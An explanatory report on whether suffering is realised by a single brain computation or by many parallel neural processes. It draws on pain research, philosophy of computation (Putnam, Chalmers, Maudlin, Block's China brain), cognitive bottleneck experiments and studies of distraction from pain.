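# Whether suffering is a single computation in the brain or is spread across parallel neural processes

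## What the question asks

Suffering, in the broad sense, is any experience that feels bad to the one who has it. Neuroscientists and philosophers largely agree that human suffering depends on the brain, but they disagree about what brain activity it consists of. Some look for a single process, with a location and a time, that is the suffering. Others think it consists of many processes running at once, none of which would be enough alone. The question is difficult partly because billions of neurons are active at once, in many regions and on many tasks, while a person in pain ordinarily feels one pain and feels it as their own.

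An essay on the website Reducing Suffering divides the experience of stepping on a tack into 24 steps, which start well before the injury and end with a decision never to use tacks again. Damage to the skin makes nerve endings in the foot fire, and neurons pass the signal up to the brain (step 12). Sensory networks there turn it into an assessment of damage (step 13). The assessment spreads through much of the brain (step 14) and joins with representations of the foot and of oneself, so that the person becomes aware that the foot hurts (step 15). Then come the words "Ouch, my foot!" (step 17). The process is less linear than the numbering suggests, because steps 18 to 22 happen "in the meanwhile". During these steps, the brain stores a memory, learns to avoid whatever led to the tack, plans the movements that will pull it out and sets off a stress response in the body, along with dozens of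 smaller reactions.

The author then asks at which step the person became conscious of the pain. Someone who thinks that consciousness is the brain-wide spread of information will choose step 14. Someone who thinks that it consists of thoughts about one's own experiences might choose step 15, and someone who ties it to speech might choose step 17. An economist who trusts only what people buy might choose steps 23 and 24. Each of these answers picks out only one or two steps, but the suffering may be a longer stretch of the process, or several strands of it together.

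### Experience, pain and the detection of damage

A state is an experience if there is something it is like to be in it. Having a tack in one's foot is an experience, though the tack itself presumably has none. Philosophers also call experience phenomenal consciousness, and they call whoever has it the subject. Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for speech and action. The two occur together in the tack story, but researchers disagree about whether they always do. Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett replied to Block that science could not study an experience to which its subject had no access.

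Pain is the main example in this debate. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, describe the two years of argument behind that wording. Three philosophers they consulted, including Peter Singer, complained that the older definition confused being in pain with how an observer can tell that someone is. It is easy to make the same mistake about suffering in the brain, because a reliable sign of suffering in a brain scan may not be the suffering itself.

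Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damage or the threat of damage. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* repeats the IASP's definition, "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli". Nociception can raise blood pressure or make a hand pull away from a hot stove without causing any feeling. *The Consciousness of Pain* reports that researchers have detected nociceptive signals in patients under anaesthesia. Pain can also occur without nociception. *Pain Perception and Modulation* gives the example of an amputee who feels pain in the missing limb. So detecting damage is not enough to make a process a candidate for suffering.

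Suffering does not require pain, since grief and nausea also feel bad. Cases of pain that does not feel bad are rarer and harder to interpret. The philosopher S. Benjamin Fink, whose argument the blog Conscious Entities discusses, quotes a woman who had undergone a lobotomy to end continual pain. Years later she reported that it was "still agonising. But I don't mind." People with pain asymbolia, a condition that can follow brain damage, also report pain but show no distress at it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases since 1928 at about 30. Fink concludes that pain is separate from its badness. The blog's author is not convinced, and suggests that these people may not have pain in quite the ordinary sense, or may feel it as though it were not theirs. The IASP definition also conflicts with Fink's conclusion, because it makes unpleasantness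 part of pain. Researchers avoid some of this dispute by speaking of pain affect, meaning the unpleasantness of a pain as distinct from its location, quality and intensity as a sensation. If a brain process realises suffering during pain, it should be the one responsible for pain affect.

Clinicians often mean something narrower by "suffering". Noe-Steinmüller, Scherbakov and colleagues (2024), in *Defining suffering in pain*, reviewed 111 articles and found no consensus on a definition. They drew on the articles to define suffering as a severely negative response to a perceived threat to one's integrity as a self and identity as a person. A tack in the foot hardly meets that definition. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* cites a finding by Body and colleagues that nearly a fifth of emergency patients who reported a high level of pain said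 they were not suffering. The narrower sense probably explains part of this finding, since many of these patients must still have felt bad. The question about parallel processes requires the broad sense, because it arises even for the pain of a tack.

### Realising an experience and causing it

A brain process can cause an experience, as striking a match causes a flame, or it can realise the experience, as the burning of hot gas makes a flame. When a process realises an experience, nothing further has to happen for the experience to occur.

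Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, use pain to illustrate the difference between causing an experience and realising it. Philosophers have long used the firing of C-fibres, a class of sensory nerve fibre, as the stock example of what pain might be. But C-fibres run to the spinal cord and fire before the pain begins, so their firing is a cause of the pain. Later brain activity, probably in parts of the prefrontal and insular cortex, realises the pain (Polák and Marvan say "implements"), though their argument does not depend on which regions these are. A cause is always distinct from its effect, so if brain processes only caused pain, pain would not be a brain process. That would be dualism, the view that mind is something over and above matter. A materialist therefore has to find a second process that is the pain itself. A dualist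 can search too, because even on a dualist view some brain events bear directly on the experience and others only lead up to it.

Finding the right process by experiment is difficult. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, compares the problem to Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower until it falls. The tower is the experience, and each block is some neural activity that accompanies it. If switching off one activity ends the experience, that activity may have been part of the experience or may only have supported it. If the experience persists, the activity may have been irrelevant, or it may have been part of the experience with a backup elsewhere. Backups are likely in a parallel brain, so a surgeon who removed a region and found the pain unchanged could not conclude that the region had played no part in it.

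### Computation, serial and parallel

A computation, such as adding up a shopping bill, is a series of steps that turns an input into an output according to rules. A physical system implements a computation when its states, and the causal links between them, match the computation's states and transitions. This is why pencil marks and abacus beads can both carry out the same sum. If suffering is a computation, a brain realises suffering by implementing the right steps. Not every theory of consciousness is compatible with this claim, and the best-known exception is integrated information theory.

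Serial processing carries out operations one after another, as a single cashier serves a queue, while parallel processing carries out many at the same time in different parts of a system. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo illustrates parallel processing with a professional tennis player, who can return a serve of up to 160 miles per hour within a few hundred milliseconds. Separate circuits in the player's retina extract the ball's location, direction and speed at the same time, and the motor cortex later sends commands to the legs, trunk, arms and wrist at the same time. The return is also partly serial, because signals must go from the eye to the brain and then to the spinal cord before any muscle moves.

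The brain needs this parallelism because its parts are slow. Luo gives about 1,000 spikes (electrical pulses) per second as the highest rate at which a neuron fires, which is a ceiling and not a typical rate. A personal computer, by his figures, performs about 10 billion additions per second. In the millisecond that the fastest neuron takes over one spike, the computer therefore finishes 10 million additions, largely in sequence. But in that same millisecond tens of billions of neurons can each be firing or silent. (A spike is not an addition, so the numbers compare pace and not power. Computers have also become more parallel, as Luo points out.)

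The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than the usual figure of 86 billion suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a count of four men's brains, which supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. Lent's group used the same method on five women's brains and found a range of 61 to 73 billion, but Lent (2025) still defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. Either figure is precise enough for this report. Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) puts the number of connections between neurons at roughly 100 trillion.

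Luo calculates how much precision parallel neurons can gain when their signals are averaged. If 100 neurons carry the same quantity, each with an independent error of about 1 in 100, a neuron that averages them has an error of 0.01/√100, or 1 in 1,000. The precise value is distributed across the 100 neurons in the sense that they carry it together and none is sufficient alone, but the average ends up in a single cell. The dispute is roughly about whether suffering resembles the 100 inputs or the cell that pools them.

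### Four things that "a single computation" can mean

The claim that suffering is a single computation runs together at least four others:

- Suffering happens in one place. Some region of the brain is where it occurs, and activity elsewhere only leads up to it or follows from it.
- Suffering happens at one moment. For each episode there is an instant at which the processing becomes an experience.
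- Suffering is one kind of computation wherever it occurs, in any person and perhaps in any animal or machine.
- Suffering is one integrated process. The activity that makes up an episode hangs together as a whole, however widely it spreads through the brain.

Unlike the other claims, the one-kind claim is about types. A type is a general sort of thing and a token is a single instance of it, so the pain one person felt from a bee sting last Tuesday is a token of the type pain. Polák and Marvan complain that neither philosophers nor neuroscientists have settled how broad a type should be, whether pain in general, the pain of bee stings or something finer. The broader the type, the bolder the one-kind claim. The hypothesis that all burning pains in humans share a computation is modest, while the hypothesis that burns, nausea and grief all share one, in humans and in octopuses, is very ambitious.

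Suffering could be a single integrated process without occurring in a single place in the brain. A telephone meeting among people in five cities is one meeting because what each person says changes what the others go on to say, but it doesn't happen in any one of those cities. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, proposes a theory of pain with this structure. In his account, pain comes from processing across widely separated circuits, and a model of the self links that processing by treating the damage, the distress and the response as belonging to one lasting individual. Some regions do more of the linking than others, but Gerrans treats them as hubs in a larger pattern.

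Conversely, two processes with no influence on each other could run in the same small piece of tissue, so suffering could occur in one place without being a single process. It could also be the same kind of computation in every instance, even if each instance lasted half a second and involved half the brain. We therefore have to match evidence to the claim it bears on. Experiments showing that no one region realises pain would be strong evidence against the claim that suffering occurs in one place, but hardly any evidence against the claim that it is a single process.

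### What depends on the answer

Whether suffering is one process or many matters little for a healthy adult with a tack in the foot. The author at Reducing Suffering observes that this person's brain goes through all the steps, so something bad has happened whichever of them matters. The author doubts that there is an objectively correct answer about which steps count as suffering, and regards the choice as partly a decision about what to care about. Researchers who look for the neural basis of experience mostly treat the answer as something to discover. On either view, the answer has consequences for brains that go through only some of the steps, such as those of fetuses, patients in a vegetative state and many animals. If suffering happens only in a particular structure in the human cortex, an animal without that structure cannot suffer. But if suffering is one kind of computation, the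 animal might carry it out in other tissue.

The answer could also affect how many subjects in a brain are suffering, and how much. If one integrated process is enough for a subject, a brain with two such processes might contain two subjects, only one of whom could speak. More processes running in parallel might make an experience worse, or they might only serve as backups.

Two variations on the essay's tack example illustrate the last point. In one, a loud bang behind the person draws attention away for a second, and the damage signal, though strong, doesn't spread through the brain. That second contained no suffering if suffering is the brain-wide spread, but it may have contained some if suffering includes the earlier stages. In the other variation, a local anaesthetic blocks the nerve just above the wound, so the nerve endings in the foot keep firing but no signal reaches the brain.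 Hardly anyone would call that suffering, and the author allows that such signals may not matter at all without the missing machinery, but does not rule out that the firing counts for a little by itself.

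## What serial and parallel computers show about where a computation is

Suffering is hard to locate in a brain in pain because so much of the brain is active at once. But even if a serial computer ran a program that suffered, we should not expect any single instruction to be the suffering, although the computer carries out only one at a time. A network of three units is enough to show why.

### A parallel network on one processor

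Take three units, A, B and C, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). At every tick of a clock all three update together, by the rules

A' = B, B' = A, C' = A or B

where the prime marks the new value. So A and B swap values, and C comes on if either of them was on. Suppose that only A is on at the start. In the order A, B, C, the state of the network is then (1,0,0). At the next tick A goes off because B was off, B comes on because A was on, and C comes on for the same reason, which gives (0,1,1). The tick after that gives (1,0,1), and A and B go on swapping for as long as the network runs.

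A single processor with three memory cells could instead update A, then B, then C. If it overwrites each cell as it goes, it first sets A to 0, the value of B. B should then take A's old value, but that 1 has been overwritten, so B becomes 0. C also becomes 0 because A and B are both 0. The result is (0,0,0), and the network stays in that state. The processor can avoid this by keeping a copy of the old state. If it reads only from the copy and writes only to the new list, it gets (0,1,1), as the parallel network did.

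C never influences what any unit does next, so four starting conditions cover all eight possible states:

| A and B at the start | Parallel network, or processor with a copy | Processor that overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| 0, 1 | (1,0,1) | (1,1,1) |
| 1, 0 | (0,1,1) | (0,0,0) |
| 1, 1 | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |

The copying method works for a network of any size whose units update in step by fixed rules. Neurons don't share a clock, but a program could approximate them with very short ticks. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections needs one addition per tick, a personal computer working at Luo's rate of 10 billion additions per second would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to compute a single tick. If each tick represents a millisecond of brain activity, the computer would take almost four months to simulate one second of pain.

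### Looking for the computation in the serial run

The processor takes several instructions to carry out the step from (1,0,0) to (0,1,1). One of them, "Write 0 in the new cell for A", concerns only A, and the processor might execute the same instruction while calculating a payroll. Halfway through the update, memory holds all of the old state and part of the new one, which never happens in the parallel network. A snapshot of memory is not enough to identify the computation either, because the digits 0, 1, 1 could be a state of this network or part of a telephone number, depending on how the program produced them and what it will do with them next. The computation is a pattern across the memory cells, the processor and the time the processor needs to work through the cells.

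When the processor keeps a copy of the old state, it can update A, B and C in any order. C, B, A gives (0,1,1) just as A, B, C does, so the programmer decides which instruction comes last in each tick. The new state is complete only after that instruction, but it would be odd if the moment of a pain depended on the programmer's choice. The processor itself is a more plausible single place, because every change passes through it. But everything else the computer does also passes through it, and between instructions it retains hardly any of the network's state. The memory cell that stands for A may also change from one tick to the next, because many programs save time by swapping the roles of the old and new lists at each tick.

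If suffering is a computation of any complexity, running it serially still takes many steps. The serial machine takes a process that a brain spreads over many neurons and spreads it over many instructions and memory cells. Suffering could still begin at a definite tick of the network, for instance when a damage signal first reaches the whole network, though that tick would last nearly three hours on the serial machine.

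### What implementing a computation takes

So far we have assumed that the processor is running the three-unit network and not some other computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that claims of this kind are true of far too many systems. He claimed that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, meaning any machine defined by a finite list of states and rules for moving between them.

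The argument can be illustrated with a rock. Its atoms are always shifting, so its exact physical state at noon differs from its state a second later. We can label the noon state (1,0,0), the next (0,1,1) and the next (1,0,1). The network then returns to (0,1,1), so we define (0,1,1) as the rock's state at either one or three seconds past noon. Under these labels, the rock has run the network. With a longer list of labels, it could run the computation of a brain in agony. John Searle likewise argued that which computation an object performs depends on the observer. If these arguments are right, either suffering is not a computation or there is agony in every rock.

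In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replied that Putnam's argument fails but exposes the need for a proper account of implementation. His earlier account, in *On implementing a computation* (1994), requires a system's causal links to match the computation's transitions reliably, even for states and inputs that never occurred. If B had been on at noon as well as A, the network would have gone to (1,1,1). Nothing about the rock corresponds to that, because the dictionary covers only what actually happened. The overwriting processor shows why the requirement is reasonable. It gets only half of the starting conditions right, but anyone who watched only a run from (1,1,0) would mistake it for a correct copy of the network.

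Reliability alone may not be enough. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that Putnam's defenders can map even the full set of transitions, including those that would happen only in other circumstances, onto a physical object if they can define its states however they like. Chalmers limits that freedom by using combinatorial-state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of sub-states, such as (1,0,0), and its rules specify how each sub-state depends on the others. Each sub-state must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require. A rock is very unlikely to meet these requirements for anything as complicated as a brain.

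This condition means that a complex computation can't happen at a single point, because an automaton with three sub-states needs at least three physical parts. Those parts can be any distance apart. A, B and C could be cells on one chip or switches in three cities joined by telephone lines, and they needn't all change at the same instant. On Chalmers's account, a computation is located wherever its parts and the links between them are.

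Some philosophers want stricter rules about what counts as a part. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, imagines a Number Mapper, a computer that stores the entire state of a human brain as one number and looks up the next number in a table. It makes all the right transitions, but each of its supposed parts is an abstraction from that one number. A rule that no piece of matter may serve as two parts would exclude it. Another possible rule would require the material of each part to be connected in space. Shiller warns that both rules might also exclude human brains, since nobody yet knows which groups of neurons make up the brain's functional parts.

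### The case that a serial copy would suffer

Functionalists hold that experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment by Chalmers, retold in another essay at Reducing Suffering. Scientists replace the neurons in a person's brain one at a time with silicon chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person's thinking and behaviour never change. If the pain of a burn faded along the way, the person would still insist that it hurt as much as ever, and it is hard to say at which chip the fading would have begun. Chalmers concludes that the pain would remain.

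The first round of replacements produces only a parallel machine built of chips. To make the machine serial, a second round would move every chip's calculations to one shared, extremely fast processor, leaving the chips only to pass on the results. Again, nothing the person said or did would change. Rosa Cao's objection, which Campero and colleagues report, applies to both rounds. A real neuron responds to many different chemicals and constantly alters its own connections, and Cao thinks these functions depend so closely on the neuron's material that a chip could not perform them. She regards this as a limit set by the laws of nature, not just by present technology.

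The essay at Reducing Suffering also proposes a test. If you could not tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, the two deserve equal moral weight. By this test, the author is inclined to give equal weight even to a mechanical Turing machine, a serial device that reads and writes one symbol at a time, that takes a million years per operation. The test assumes part of what it is meant to prove, because a serial copy can fail to tell itself from you only if it is conscious. The author acknowledges a hidden assumption about who "you" are, and in 2016 judged the test slightly inadequate. The essay has a better reply to the objection that a serial run is only meaningless updates to a list of numbers. It argues that a brain, at the scale of particles, is also just a "bunch of dumb updates", and that the mind appears only in the larger pattern.

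Standard definitions of computation specify the steps but not how long each one takes, so a second of pain that took four months to compute would still be a second of pain. Shiller asks what would happen if someone paused the million-year Turing machine for a thousand years in the middle of an experience, and whether the experience would stretch over the gap or the subject would feel nothing in between. Campero and colleagues allow that correct timing may be part of some computations, as it is in any program that has to respond to events in real time. They see this as a reason to expand the concept of computation rather than abandon functionalism. Including timing would, however, rule out very slow serial copies of those computations.

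### The nation of China

Ned Block's 1978 thought experiment tests functionalism on a system that is parallel and widely scattered. Each citizen of China keeps track of one neuron and carries a radio. When that neuron would fire, the citizen calls the people who represent its neighbours, and they work out whether their own neurons should fire. The whole population controls a robot body, which supplies its sensory signals and carries out its movements. If everyone does this correctly, the nation goes through the same changes of state as a human brain. With about 1.4 billion people and 86 billion neurons, each person would have to handle about sixty neurons in turn, so a realistic version would be partly serial. Block expected most people to doubt that the nation, as distinct from its citizens, would feel anything if the robot stepped on a tack.

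It isn't obvious what produces the doubt about Block's nation. Distance may contribute. A rule that the material of each functional part must be together in one place would exclude the nation if its parts were scattered groups of people, but human brains might fail that rule too. The doubt could equally come from the slowness of radio calls, or from the fact that the components are people with minds of their own. We also find it hard to see pain in a diagram of neurons exchanging chemicals, and we know that intuition misleads us in that case. Block's case shows that functionalism has a consequence many people find incredible, but it is weak evidence that distance prevents suffering.

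### Maudlin's argument and idle machinery

Tim Maudlin's 1989 argument is a more serious challenge because it relies less on intuitions about strange machines. It uses the requirement that answered Putnam's argument about computation, which is that whether a system implements a computation depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances.

Suppose we record the three-unit network passing through the states (1,0,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), then build a player that sets three cells to those values in order without reading the cells. The player does not implement the network, because if someone switched a cell by hand, it would continue with the recording anyway. Now suppose we add a processor that computes the network's states correctly, and a trigger that starts it only if a cell departs from the recording. The combined machine would respond correctly to any change, so it seems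 to implement the network, even though the processor never starts during an undisturbed run. If we then jam the trigger, the machine no longer implements the network, but an undisturbed run goes exactly as before. If that computation were a pain, jamming a part that was never going to move would have ended the pain. Maudlin, who named his imaginary machine Olympia, used such cases to argue that experience can't depend on computation alone, because experience depends on what a system actually does.

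Colin Klein, cited by Campero and colleagues, offers some support from medicine for the view that inactive parts do not matter. Anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. But a drug that changes what neurons do cannot show what would happen if only their unused capacities changed. Some theorists, including proponents of integrated information theory, accept that inactive parts can matter. A unit that is off can also affect other units, since in our network A goes off because B was off.

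Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, require more than ordinary implementation. The states must be real divisions within the system, and the parts that account for what it would have done in other circumstances must also take part in what it actually does. The correct serial processor meets this second condition because, at each tick, it reads the cell whose alteration would change the outcome. Olympia does not, because its response to such a change would depend on a trigger and a spare processor that are both idle. By this standard Olympia lacks the right organisation whether or not the trigger is jammed, so jamming it does not remove that organisation. That answers Maudlin's case, but it is less clear what the standard implies about a neuron that receives signals throughout an episode of pain without firing.

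Kanai and Ma compare systems by their internal organisation. They treat two states as the same only if the parts inside would give the same readings after every permitted intervention followed by every possible sequence of inputs. Their example has two units, x and y, and an outside input u. At each tick, x takes the previous value of y, and y turns on if exactly one of x and u was on. Only x is visible from outside. One machine keeps x and y in two lasting registers. A second has no loops and uses a new pair of components for every tick. A third looks up the right output in a table. All three can produce the same outputs, but they respond differently to interventions. Holding y at 1 takes one intervention in the register machine and a separate intervention for every tick in the loopless one. It is impossible in the table, which has no component for y.

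Kanai and Ma then prove that if experience depends on this internal organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same experience, even if we call it a simulation. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions, so the conclusion depends on whether experience does depend on this organisation. They don't claim that present computers have the required organisation.

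They also leave open the scale at which to compare two systems, and whether a serial copy matches the original depends on that scale. Our processor matches the parallel network if we inspect them once per tick, but not if we inspect them once per instruction. Campero and colleagues say that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions but cannot use the same methods. A functionalist who thinks only the sequence of network states matters should expect the serial copy to suffer, but one who thinks the method matters, down to which changes happen at the same time, need not expect this.

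### Jumbled and interleaved processes

Shiller has a different worry about computations whose parts have little independent existence. In one of his cases, a publisher issues a yearly atlas that records the state of every neuron in a single brain. The editors work out each new edition from the one before, so the brain's activity unfolds in print over decades. He thinks such cases call for some requirement of integrity, meaning that the material that implements each part and state should form a coherent grouping.

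Ordinary computers may also lack integrity. Neurons act on one another directly, whereas a number in memory changes only when a processor fetches and updates it. When our network runs serially, the memory cell for A does not act directly on the cell for B. A functionalist can answer that changing A still changes B, through the processor. Shiller also considers a rule that each part should keep the same material over time, which a processor that swaps its two lists would break. He is ambivalent about most of these rules and thinks integrity alone gives somewhat weak support for each.

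Suppose that one processor runs two copies of the three-unit network, X and Y, and alternates between them cell by cell. Changing a cell in X never alters anything in Y, so by Chalmers's standard there are two computations, however finely the processor interleaves them. It is harder to say whether there would be two subjects. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller 2025) describes a real case. Clusters of graphics processors, chips that do many calculations in parallel, often interleave the computations behind many different chatbot replies. If one of those computations would produce experience when run alone, the cluster might contain many minds or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

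A third possibility is that the experiences blend. If X were a computation of pain and Y one of relief, a single subject might feel a mixture of the two. Functionalists have a reason to doubt this. X runs exactly as it would have run alone, so such a mixture could never affect anything that either copy remembered, said or did.

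## The serial stream of thought in a parallel brain

In one respect, the brain is a parallel network that behaves like a serial computer. Billions of its neurons work at once, yet a person can hardly add up a bill and follow a conversation without losing track of one of them. Zheng and Meister (2024) note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, even though examining them all at once would give a player a powerful advantage. If suffering belongs to this serial stream of thought, that would be some reason to call it a single process.

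Zheng and Meister offer an evolutionary explanation for the limit. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from predators, and an animal in one place can make only one movement at a time. Thought may have inherited this restriction, though they admit that this doesn't tell us which circuits enforce it. People are also aware mainly of the results of the brain's parallel work, and those results arrive in sequence. According to Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, each step of thought involves massively parallel processing that introspection cannot reach.

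### Dennett's virtual machine

In *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1993) attributes the serial stream of thought to a virtual machine that runs on the brain's parallel hardware. The hardware consists of specialist circuits, mostly inherited from other animals, for jobs such as ducking, grasping and recognising faces. These circuits all work at once, forming and dissolving coalitions, and the succession of winning coalitions makes up a roughly serial train of thought. Some of the order is innate. Much of the rest comes from what Dennett calls "microhabits of thought", which people discover for themselves or pick up from their culture, mostly through language. A child who learns long division by muttering each step is probably acquiring a habit of this kind.

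The computer analogy shows that a machine can behave serially without serial hardware. Dennett calls the virtual machine "von Neumannesque", after John von Neumann, whose computer design carries out instructions one at a time, but he denies that its seriality is hard-wired. The analogy therefore gives no reason to look for a central processor in the brain. Dennett also thinks it leaves no room for an inner display of experience beyond what the circuits do with information.

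### Two tasks at once

Psychologists have measured the limit by giving people two simple tasks in quick succession. The second response comes late, even when the tasks involve different senses and movements. This delay is called the psychological refractory period.

Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, had people judge whether a number on a screen was larger or smaller than 45, and whether a tone was high or low. One group got the number first and another got the tone first, and the gap between the two varied up to about a second. Sigman and Dehaene assumed that each task has three stages (perception, decision and movement) and that only the decision stage can't run for both tasks at once.

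They tested this by making the number task harder in three ways. A number close to 45 takes longer to judge. When the number came first and the gap was short, a close number delayed the answer to the tone by about 100 milliseconds, roughly as much as it delayed the answer to the number. Requiring two taps instead of one slowed the number response by 175 milliseconds but did not delay the tone response, so the next decision could start while the person was still tapping. When the number came second, spelling it out as a word slowed the number response by 68 milliseconds after a long gap but had no significant effect after a short one. People could apparently read the word while the tone decision was finishing.

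The delay depends on the gap between the two stimuli. With gaps of up to 350 milliseconds, presenting the second stimulus earlier only lengthened the delay, and the response came no sooner. By 600 milliseconds the interference had gone. This implies that the second response was between 350 and 600 milliseconds late when both stimuli appeared together. For the easiest version of the number task, Sigman and Dehaene estimated that the decision took 550 milliseconds, and perception and movement together only 180.

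Responses to whichever task came first were about 150 milliseconds slower than the three-stage model predicts. In a follow-up, *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* (2006), Sigman and Dehaene made it uncertain which task would come first, and found that people actively prepare for a task as well as dealing with stimuli in the order they arrive.

### A serial program made of parallel steps

Zylberberg and colleagues suggest how neurons could produce such a queue. In their model, thought consists of productions, rules that each pair a condition with an action. In one of their examples, a person watches a central patch of moving dots. If the dots drift upwards, the person must attend to an upper patch, and if downwards, to a lower one. The person then moves their eyes in the direction the chosen patch is moving.

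Each possible production has a group of neurons that gathers evidence from the senses and from memory. The groups inhibit one another, and the first to reach a threshold wins. Its burst of activity spreads widely and changes what is in memory, here by recording which patch now matters. The changed memory then biases the next competition, which decides the eye movement. The order of the steps comes from these competitions, not from a clock or central processor.

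In 2011 this was largely a conceptual scheme. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulated network that stored and compared the values of variables in simplified arithmetic and block-moving problems. A simulation can show that neurons could work this way, but it is hardly proof that they do. The 2011 paper describes strict seriality as only a first approximation. People who add 2 to a number and compare the result with 5 seem to start comparing before they have finished adding.

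An older argument also suggests that each step of thought must involve many processes running in parallel. As the philosopher Ron Mallon describes it in lecture notes, a person can make many complex judgements within a second, but a neuron can change state only 100 to 1,000 times in that second. The computation behind a judgement must therefore fit into 100 to 1,000 successive steps, and classical symbol-processing AI programs take many more. Supporters of neural networks used this "100-step" constraint to argue against such programs.

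Mallon objects that what counts as a step depends on how complex a step may be, since clicking "print" is one step for the user and a great many for the computer. Mallon also argues that a classical program need not be serial, since someone could build one that manipulates many symbols at once. Both objections seem right as a defence of classical AI, but the constraint still limits how long a chain of neural events can be. A decision that takes 550 milliseconds has room for between 55 and 550 successive changes of state, however many neurons work in parallel. The same limit applies to pain that starts within a second of stepping on a tack, so any elaborate computation behind it must involve many processes running in parallel, each with relatively few successive steps.

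### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's estimate suggests that the serial stage lets through very little information. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters per word and about 1 bit per character (English is very predictable), that makes 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this means the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

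The rate is similar for tasks that don't depend on finger speed. A champion who studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. Across the dozen activities in Zheng and Meister's survey, the rates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. The 6 million cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times as much as the typist uses.

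*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the limit for a reader at a few tens of bits per second, but the difference from Zheng and Meister's estimate is small beside a factor of 100 million. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised a more serious objection in The New York Times (2024). He accepted the estimate for conscious tasks but said it omits the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious processing, but their reply concerns what the senses teach a developing brain, so it does not answer his point about posture. They calculate that kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes learned only about 2 bits from the experience.

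For suffering, the more important limitation is the definition of the rate. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate includes only information that changes the outcome of a task. Pressing a key harder than usual adds nothing, because the text stays the same. By the same rule, a typist's toothache adds nothing unless it alters what the typist writes. Ten bits per second may be the right rate for typing, but it doesn't measure how much the typist feels.

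### Distraction and pain

If pain needs the same limited stage of processing as deliberate thought, a demanding task should reduce pain, and demanding tasks do lower pain ratings. In *Effects of Executive Functions and Cognitive Variables in Experimentally Induced Acute Pain*, pain-free volunteers compared each item in a series with the one before it (a one-back task) or the one two places back (a two-back task). Their ratings of the induced pain fell by 28.6 points during the one-back task (95% confidence interval 17.9 to 39.3) and by 33.1 points during the two-back task (23.3 to 42.8). Setting other factors aside, the task accounted for about 58% of the variation in ratings, which is a large effect.

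*Distraction from pain* reports a smaller effect. Its F statistic, F(1, 38) = 7.66, corresponds to about 17% of the variation on the same measure. Task difficulty affected ratings of painful heat but not of harmless warmth. It affected ratings of unpleasantness as well as intensity, which suggests that distraction can change the emotional side of pain.

Results from clinics are less consistent. *The effect of music and distraction on pain and anxiety during colonoscopy* pooled 12 trials of distraction with 1,163 patients and found that pain scores fell by an average of 1.59 points (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 2.39). Results varied widely between trials, and the endoscopist was unaware of the patient's group in only three of them. Asefi Rad and Wippert (2024), in *Insights into pain distraction and the impact of pain catastrophizing*, describe the effectiveness of distraction as still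 inconclusive.

A lower pain rating during a distracting task may mean that there was less pain, or that there was just as much but the person had less access to it. Ratings alone can't separate these explanations, but measurements of the nervous system help a little. *Distraction by a cognitive task has a higher impact on electrophysiological measures* found that a one-back task reduced both the ratings and the brain's electrical response to painful stimulation. The introduction to *Pain attenuation during task* describes work by Bushnell and colleagues on monkeys, in which neurons in the brainstem responded more strongly to heat when the heat mattered for the animal's task. These neurons are in one of the first relays for sensation from the face, long before any stage of decision. If attention alters the signal that early, distraction probably reduces the pain itself to some extent, though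 how much of the fall in ratings this explains is unknown.

The two-back task is also a weak test of the idea that pain and thought compete for a single channel. It should occupy the channel more than the one-back task does, but it lowered ratings by only 4.4 points more, and the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.2, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

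### From serial thought to a single process of suffering

It is roughly true that deliberate thought passes through a stage that handles one thing at a time. If suffering occurs at that stage, then suffering is one process, but the evidence for the stage does little to show that suffering occurs there. Sigman and Dehaene found that people could read a number while making another decision, but had to wait to make a decision about the number. Their reaction times can't show whether people experienced the number during the wait, so the bottleneck may limit decision and report without limiting experience.

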